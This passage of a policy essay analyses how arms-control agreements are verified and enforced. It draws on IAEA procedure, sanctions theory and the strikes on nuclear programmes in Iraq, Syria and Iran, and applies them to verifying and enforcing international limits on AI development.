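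Somebody then has to judge the evidence. Under the IAEA Statute, reports of a violation pass quickly from inspectors to the Board of Governors to the Security Council, but the Arms Control Association says the process is slower in practice. The director general may first try to settle the matter with the accused state. Safeguards agreements oblige the Board to give that state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The governors represent countries with their own interests and alliances, and they often prefer to ask for more inspections. When the Board reported Romania and Libya to the Council, it did so "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action.

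According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA Board had routinely reported earlier violators, such as Iraq and North Korea. Iran's case took much longer. An exile group revealed secret Iranian facilities in August 2002, and the United States soon pressed the IAEA to use the word "non-compliance", which would have sent the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid the word. The agency's lawyers decided that the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, could choose whether to use it, and he used "breaches" instead in his November 2003 report.

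The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The finding alone took 37 months. Governments could tolerate this delay because Iran was still building its first enrichment plants and was years away from a bomb. The same delay would be far too long for a state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

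The Board was more divided when it next made a finding against Iran, in June 2025. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and eleven abstained, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack*. Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* recounts that Iran rejected the finding and accused the director general of partiality. Other states can still act on a disputed finding, but they will have more trouble persuading anyone to join them.

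Governments can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" procedure. UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned on schedule, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

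### Why states refuse inspections

More intrusive inspections would shorten detection time, but even states that are not cheating have reasons to refuse them. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it.

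Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that monitoring catches the attempt if it does not. G is the cheater's gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of trying, and S is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal deters cheating if:

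[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, a cheater with a 10% chance of success per period is deterred if monitoring catches at least 22% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 25% and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch 87%. A state that can break out faster therefore has to accept much closer inspection.

Inspection also has an upper limit, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If inspections at that limit catch 60% of attempts, only the first of the two deals is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

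The clearest evidence that inspections can threaten a regime's security comes from Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

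Better-protected inspections might still not have prevented the war. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to avoid permanent inspection.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

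The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they negotiated the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed much narrower ones. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

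Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to cover different periods and weapons. The arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly affected some very large arms races. The cases are weaker evidence about how often the trade-off is the main obstacle to a treaty, since governments also reject treaties because of domestic politics or because they hope to win the race.

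### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The physical parts of a large AI project are fairly easy to see. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses. But the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites would use only about as much power as eighteen homes.

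Outsiders who find a data centre can't tell from that alone whether its chips are training a banned model or running a permitted one. A better algorithm is hard to find because it may exist only as a few files and an idea in somebody's head, and copied weights are just as hard to find. Copying a model removes nothing, so an inspector can't detect it the way they could detect missing uranium, by weighing what is left.

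AI inspections are also likely to face a severe trade-off between transparency and security. An IAEA inspector can count containers of uranium without learning how to design a bomb, but an AI inspector who examines training code may see the methods that give a company or country its lead.

### Six ways to check an AI agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how governments could check AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A government would declare its large clusters and what they were doing. Inspectors would then have to confirm that:

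- the chips really did the declared work;
- the work followed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- the country had no hidden clusters.

A cheater will choose the kind of site that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the cheater will build a hidden site, and the whole system will catch about 30% of violations.

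Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential checking | Hard to secure against a state; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
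| Analogue sensors | Power meters estimate total use, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard to prove to other countries |

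If the six layers were independent and each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 98%. Under the same assumptions, the three that rely on people would catch 88%. But those three are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Margins of error matter more as clusters grow. If power meters were accurate to within 5%, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 of them, which is enough for a large project by Baker and colleagues' definition.

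The technical layers are meant to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. In one version, inspectors would send their tests into a protected part of the chip, which would return only a small result, such as pass or fail. This resembles the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Britain's AISI has piloted the technique with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. The layers that rely on people are ready soonest because they need no new technology.

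### Would human inspectors be enough?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China don't have to wait for the technical layers. Each could place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, which the paper calls whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of how the chips are used, but they could not change anything.

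Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records and check compliance with fairly detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work alone on improving AI. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared clusters, and check satellite images and electricity use.

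One objection is that the inspectors would learn the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can steal most of them anyway, because staff move between companies and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. This is a fair point about secrets that have already leaked, but stealing some of a company's methods takes time and may fail, while reading access to all its code would reveal them at once. The United States is ahead, so it would probably give away more secrets than it learned.

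Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades to count warheads. But those inspectors had narrow tasks. Inspecting a whole lab is closer to the inspections anywhere at any time that both sides had rejected for the missiles banned in 1987.

Inspectors could also spread the technology they were supposed to contain. An inspector who can read a company's training code can remember or copy it, and if inspectors could also read the weights, a single leak could be permanent. Governments could keep the weights out of reach and make inspectors work on monitored machines, but this would make it harder to check which model the company was running.

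A determined government might also move its best researchers and some undeclared chips to a military site, leaving the company's records in order. Resident inspectors would notice if many well-known researchers disappeared, but they might miss a small team or a project in which AI systems did most of the research.

Choussat and Khoja are right that a slowdown could begin without new technology if both governments wanted one. Human inspectors would make it very difficult to run a large secret project at a known company. Inspections would be less reliable under a permanent control, because a government would have decades to learn how to deceive the inspectors.

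### How short an AI breakout could be

Nobody can estimate the breakout time for superintelligence well, because nobody knows how much computing it would need. It is easier to estimate how quickly a government could complete a training run of a given size if it took over chips already in place. At half speed, each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so N of them would complete a run of C operations in about C / (N × 10^15) seconds.

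| Chips | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The shortest times are underestimates, because large clusters waste more of their capacity. A site with 100,000 chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon. Models trained with more compute than that already exist, so a cheater would have to go much further to build something new and dangerous. But it could prepare its code and data in secret beforehand, and if its researchers had also found methods ten times as efficient, the chips could do the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run in about 28 hours.

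Resident inspectors could detect a seizure of the chips within hours, if only because guards had locked them out. Agreeing that the seizure was a violation would probably take longer. Snapback, which was unusually quick by UN standards, allowed thirty days, more than twice as long as the twelve-day run.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by making the chips harder to misuse. Choussat and Khoja suggest converting some data centres so that they can run models but not train them from scratch. If undoing the conversion took two months in full view of inspectors, other governments would have two more months to respond. The 2015 deal with Iran worked in a similar way. Iran put most of its working centrifuges into storage and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, which by American estimates lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

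Governments could also agree to temporarily pause a suspected cluster while they argue over unclear evidence, which Baker and colleagues list as a possible response. An innocent country would lose a few weeks of computing, but the pause would keep a guilty one from finishing the prohibited work in the meantime. The agreement could treat a refusal to pause as a violation, so nobody would first have to prove what the chips were doing.

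A pact led by two powers would have no neutral body able to overrule either of them. If the United States or China accused the other, the accused country would help run the agreement's governing council. Each government would probably judge the evidence for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. That could be much faster than a vote of 35 states, but other countries would have little reason to trust the result, and a false alarm could end the agreement.

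## Sanctions, sabotage and bombing in nuclear cases

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article, "After Detection—What?" Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing about how to detect secret ones. Iklé thought they had paid too little attention to what to do after catching a violator. A government that expected to be caught might still cheat if it thought it could talk others out of responding, or could live with the response. Roberts (2001) points out in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that people who remember the question usually take it as rhetorical, although Iklé tried to answer it.

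### How much punishment it takes to deter a state

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already given the basic condition. The risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Let G be what a state gains by cheating successfully, S what it loses if others punish it, and x the chance that they both catch and punish it. If punishment also takes away the gain, cheating is worth (1 − x)G − xS on average. The state does better to comply if:

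x > G / (G + S)

With G = 10 and S = 5, the chance of punishment, x, has to exceed two thirds. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of violations and other governments would punish half of those. The chance of punishment is then 45%, which is too low to deter a violation. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 50%. The table keeps G at 10 and shows how willing other governments would have to be to impose different levels of punishment.

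| Loss from punishment (S) | Chance of punishment needed | Willingness needed if inspectors detect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is high enough | None is high enough |
| 5 | 67% | 74% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 30 | 25% | 28% |

The top row corresponds to what Iklé called restorative measures, which only return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. A cheater then risks nothing by trying. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted by Roberts). Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than before. But Iklé warned that they also require sacrifices from the other side, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

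The formula assumes that punishment removes the gain. But a state that already has a working bomb usually keeps it under sanctions, so it keeps G even when punished. The condition is then x > G / S. With G = 10 and S = 5, x would have to exceed 2, and no probability is that high. This may be one reason sanctions did not make India or Pakistan give up their arsenals after the 1998 tests. It also means governments have to act before a programme succeeds, when the evidence is weakest.

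### Why governments hesitate to punish

Punishing a violation can damage other policies that a government cares about more. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan because of its enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the law requiring the cutoff in 1981, and aid resumed on a large scale until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a bomb.

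Many governments also have little to gain from punishing a distant state. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little in Iraq's. A country that joins sanctions loses trade, while most of the extra security goes to the violator's neighbours. If every member reasons this way, none acts, even when all would be safer acting together.

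Governments that do not want to act can dispute the evidence instead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and failed to persuade critics that the factory had made weapons. According to Roberts, many American allies came to regard the United States as unreliable on such evidence, though some also found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing violators.

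Military action avoids the Security Council's vetoes but invites retaliation. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plants but negotiated instead. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in response to an attack.

Failing to punish one violation may make others more likely. Kaplow (2014) argues that states comply partly because they expect others to, so a regime's track record should affect later compliance. Kaplow tested this on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime and found strong support. A government that does not punish an ally's violation therefore weakens the threat against everyone else, although this effect is easy to ignore at the time.

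### Why sanctions look less effective than they are

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. He finds that sanctions have failed over the same period to halt programmes already under way. Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite sanctions, and Miller argues that such visible failures make the record of sanctions look worse than it is.

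Looking only at cases where sanctions were imposed creates a selection effect, because it leaves out governments that the threat alone deterred. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, and fifteen of them depend so heavily on American trade and aid that the threat of sanctions stops them. The other five start programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on all five, and one gives up. The imposed sanctions worked in only one case out of five, but the policy as a whole stopped sixteen governments out of twenty.

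Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* cites as evidence that nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since. It adds that the states most dependent on the United States were also the most likely to abstain. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book in a roundtable for ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, found the argument convincing.

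The decline after 1980 is weak evidence by itself, because NPT membership was growing and nuclear suppliers were tightening their rules at the same time. Those changes also affected states that were not dependent, so they explain the link with dependence less well. But many of the countries that depended on American aid also had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb. The threat of losing that protection may have mattered more than the threat to their trade.

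South Korea and Taiwan had already started work toward nuclear weapons when the United States made them stop. The United States threatened its alliance with South Korea and held up a loan for a power reactor there, and South Korea gave up its French plutonium plant in early 1976. Taiwan promised that year not to extract plutonium, but in the 1980s it secretly began work on a new facility. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then made Taiwan end the work and shut down its largest research reactor.

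These cases limit Miller's claim about ongoing programmes. Pressure can stop an ongoing programme if the state has a great deal to lose. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, reactor fuel and much of its security, so S was very large. But the United States had to keep watching Taiwan for more than a decade after the first promise, and it needed an informant to catch the second attempt.

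### Does joining the treaty make a difference?

Almost every state that American pressure restrained also joined the NPT, which makes it hard to tell how much the treaty achieved. A government that never wanted a bomb loses little by joining, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Of 13 statistical studies of the question, six linked membership with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

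Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study that CSIS describes. Each observation covered one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances held for ten years, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue the bomb at some point.

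Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, and if such governments tend to stay outside the treaty, the study overstates the effect of membership. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began. The study is still the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, although the true effect could be much smaller than the gap between 6.65% and 1.14%.

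Treaty membership brings inspections, trade, international pressure and possibly a greater fear of attack. The study does not separate their effects, so it does not show whether bombing makes the treaty work.

### Who bombs nuclear plants, and why

Governments have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The attacks include Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War and strikes on Iranian plants during the Iran-Iraq War. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national programmes.

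Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, as they recount in Good Authority. They recorded attacks that governments seriously considered but decided against, as well as those they carried out, because they needed both to tell what makes an attack more likely. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they analysed cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had recently fought the country building the bomb, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies.

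The study estimated the strength of the link with past fighting at 2.84 on its statistical scale, with a standard error of 1.01, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the choice of cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Their finding describes the average case, and the United States' decision not to bomb North Korea in 1994 looks like an exception. The finding also suggests that attackers act on their fear of a particular enemy more than on the treaty's rules. When South Africa built its six warheads, none of its neighbours was strong enough to bomb the plants, and no other country bombed them.

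*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether bombing affects proliferation. This is hard to establish because it requires guessing what the attacked country would have done otherwise. Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria had very different results.

### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to this, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing an attempt.

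The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi accounts of the programme in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraqi scientists had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb before the strike, but that Iraq had no organised weapons programme. Saddam Hussein ordered one after the strike. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead the work, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret with as little foreign help as possible. By one widely quoted estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

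Defenders of the strike can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Without the reactor, it had to use a slower, harder method. But the new programme was also better hidden. The inspectors who visited Tuwaitha missed it, and American bombers missed much of it during the war. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, the strike might have led to an Iraqi bomb that nobody expected. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can raise the long-term risk even if it destroys its target, and the Iraqi record supports her.

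The strike on Syria went better for Israel. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. Syria had been building it with North Korean help and had not declared it to the IAEA. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb it. Israel said nothing publicly for years, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that anything important had happened and avoid having to retaliate. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

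Syria depended on one plant that it could not easily replace without North Korea. The reactor had not started, so bombing it released no radioactive fuel. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult. In 2014 Islamic State captured much of the surrounding province, and supporters of the strike often point out that the group might otherwise have captured a reactor.

The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building bombed in Syria was very likely a reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council the next month, nearly four years after the strike, and the Council did nothing. The bombing stopped a violation that the treaty's own procedure would probably have dealt with much too late.

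### Iran under sanctions and sabotage

Iran had its own enrichment technology and far more plants than Syria. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran was about to start enriching uranium in a test set of 164 centrifuges. The Council imposed sanctions that December, but by late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

The United States and Israel also turned to sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer program smuggled into the enrichment plant at Natanz, made centrifuges spin too fast and then almost stop, while operators saw normal readings. Neither government has admitted responsibility, but according to Choussat's essay, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, no ordinary criminal group had the motive or resources for such an operation. Stuxnet went undiscovered for over five years, according to the same essay.

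Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. These operations probably delayed Iran by months. Attackers could repeat them, but Iran learned from each one what to guard against.

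In 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Iran's oil exports, which fell by about half. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to get the sanctions eased, and serious negotiations followed. Iran had kept its centrifuges running under the sanctions, but now it had a reason to trade them away. It did so in the 2015 deal, and the Security Council lifted its own sanctions.

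This worked only as long as both sides kept their promises. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them. In Iklé's condition, S no longer depended on whether Iran cheated. Because Iran was already being punished, it had less to lose by breaking the rules.

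Sabotage also provoked Iran to enrich uranium further. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran again blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich to 60%, a level it had never reached.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. In its resolution, IAEA (2025), the Board listed five resolutions since 2020 in which it had asked Iran to cooperate, and accused Iran of cleaning up places that inspectors wanted to examine. Israel started bombing Iran the next day. On 22 June American aircraft dropped very large penetrating bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain, and the United States also struck Isfahan. The campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

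Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the return of UN sanctions that September did not bring the inspectors back. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting lasted 40 days, and Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that broke down at times. In September 2026 the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

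News outlets disagree about whether the 2026 war included new attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were all attacked again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both accounts could be right if the later strikes were small.

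### Fifteen months to report Iran

The Board had to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but it repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to cooperate. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, recounts that the Board deferred the report in September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026. Iran allowed no inspections in the three months before the referral.

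On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, almost fifteen months after finding it non-compliant on 12 June 2025. The delay in 2005 and 2006 was about five months. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, which would make the recent delay three months, but the Board's own text from that month, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), recalls the 2025 finding and repeats it.

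IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral itself imposes no new sanctions. Any new sanctions would face the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had not supported the resolution and argued that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the failures cited in it.

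Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. The four Western governments replied in November that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors were ready to go. Then, in mid-November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, stated other conditions, saying that inspectors could not return until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands had been met. He also suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, the worry has some basis, because an honest report on the damage would help anyone planning another strike. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

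### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran knows what happened to its uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's last estimate, from just before the strikes of June 2025, was 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency says the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Bombing the large plants made this harder, but Iran would not need a large plant. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 62 SWU per bomb. A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, a fifth of that assumed in the earlier example, could enrich enough for one bomb in about three weeks. Iran would also need working centrifuges, a way to recover the uranium if it lies under rubble, and people who know how to turn it into a weapon.

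Shortly before the strikes in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited. The agency is increasingly concerned about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

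The other worry is Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. The Times of Israel reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found more traffic on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. The think tank's analysts thought the site could not yet enrich uranium, but they could neither confirm nor rule out Israel's claim that Iran had moved centrifuges there.

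However, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged plants since June 2025. In November, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that economic pressure had removed the need for military action.

The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment, and Iran had not tested a bomb by early December 2026. But until June 2025, inspectors could regularly measure the most dangerous part of Iran's stockpile. If Iran decided to build a bomb now, governments would have to rely on spies and satellites to find out. The strikes probably increased the average time Iran would need to build one, but also made it much harder to know whether the work has begun.

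### Does the treaty work only because of bombing?

The best argument for Choussat's claim that the NPT depends on its members' willingness to bomb is that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. If a government never starts a programme because it expects an attack, historians will find no programme and no attack. Miller found this kind of hidden deterrence for sanctions, and bombing could have the same effect.

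Force can also work when sanctions do not, because it does not need the Security Council's approval and can remove the forbidden capability instead of only penalizing the state for pursuing it. In the worked example, a 45% chance of punishment deters a state once S rises from 5 to a little over 12, a level of harm that bombing could easily reach. Syria lost its reactor and did not rebuild it. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. North Korea, which could threaten Seoul, is the only NPT member to have left the treaty and built a bomb.

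Fear of attack was probably one reason Libya gave up its nuclear program, but nobody can say how much it mattered. Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and it had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States before the invasion of Iraq began. The seizure of the ship carrying its centrifuge parts in October 2003 also left it with little to hide.

The hidden threat of bombing should have been strongest for states with powerful enemies nearby. Yet Iraq started a larger programme after Israel bombed its reactor, Syria built a reactor after Iraq's was bombed, and Iran expanded enrichment after Syria's was bombed. The threat might still have deterred other states, but these three were the ones that Israel or the United States would most plausibly have bombed.

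Most of the states that never acquired nuclear weapons, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never faced a serious threat of bombing. The United States stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs by threatening to withdraw support, and South Africa dismantled its own warheads. The Nonproliferation Treaty already had 91 members six years before Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

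The record also gives little support to the claim that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do the bombing. Israel, which has never joined, carried out the 1981 and 2007 strikes alone. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the 1981 attack on Iraq. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, but as part of a war over Kuwait. The first time a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT openly bombed another member's enrichment plants to stop its programme was in 2025, when the treaty had been in force for 55 years.

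Bombing can give states a reason to leave the treaty, as Iranian MPs have discussed doing, or to build a weapon. Tehran Times' *Trust in NP is steadily eroding* reports a panel discussion at which Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that more countries may want nuclear weapons if the treaty no longer makes them safer. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said that attacks on inspected plants could encourage proliferation. The Iranian newspaper has an interest in this conclusion, but neither Davenport nor Rauf speaks for Iran. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) argue that any country would want a nuclear deterrent after a threat like President Trump's on 7 April to destroy Iran's "civilization". Mousavian is a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, and Frank von Hippel is an American physicist.

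No state has built nuclear weapons while under NPT safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Bombing may have contributed to this impressive record in Syria and perhaps in Iran. But even if the United States and Israel had never bombed anyone, alliances, trade and doubts about the bomb's value would still have given most of the countries that could have built it reasons not to. Choussat is right that a permanent control needs some way to act against a state that refuses to comply. In most nuclear cases, the most effective way has been to threaten to withdraw American support, which has worked best on states that received a lot of it.

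## Enforcing limits on AI against a state that refuses

American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on the United States. The MIRI draft treaty would use AI chips to create a similar dependence. Countries that joined could buy advanced chips and run them under supervision, and the rest would have to do without. If a country went ahead anyway, members could turn to sanctions, sabotage and finally force.

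### From export controls to force

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Even members would need both the United States and China to agree before importing the machines that make chips. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could import the machines, build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could stop that too.

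Supply is concentrated enough for export controls to work at first, since TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* warns that such controls can delay a technology's spread without necessarily containing it for good. Higher costs mainly affect actors who were only just able or willing to pay.

For a country that continues a forbidden project even without permission to buy chips, the draft lists trade sanctions, asset and visa restrictions, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After these come "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. To take such action, a member would need credible evidence of a forbidden project, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would also have to announce its targets and what would make it stop, and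 it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. In an emergency, it could skip the sanctions.

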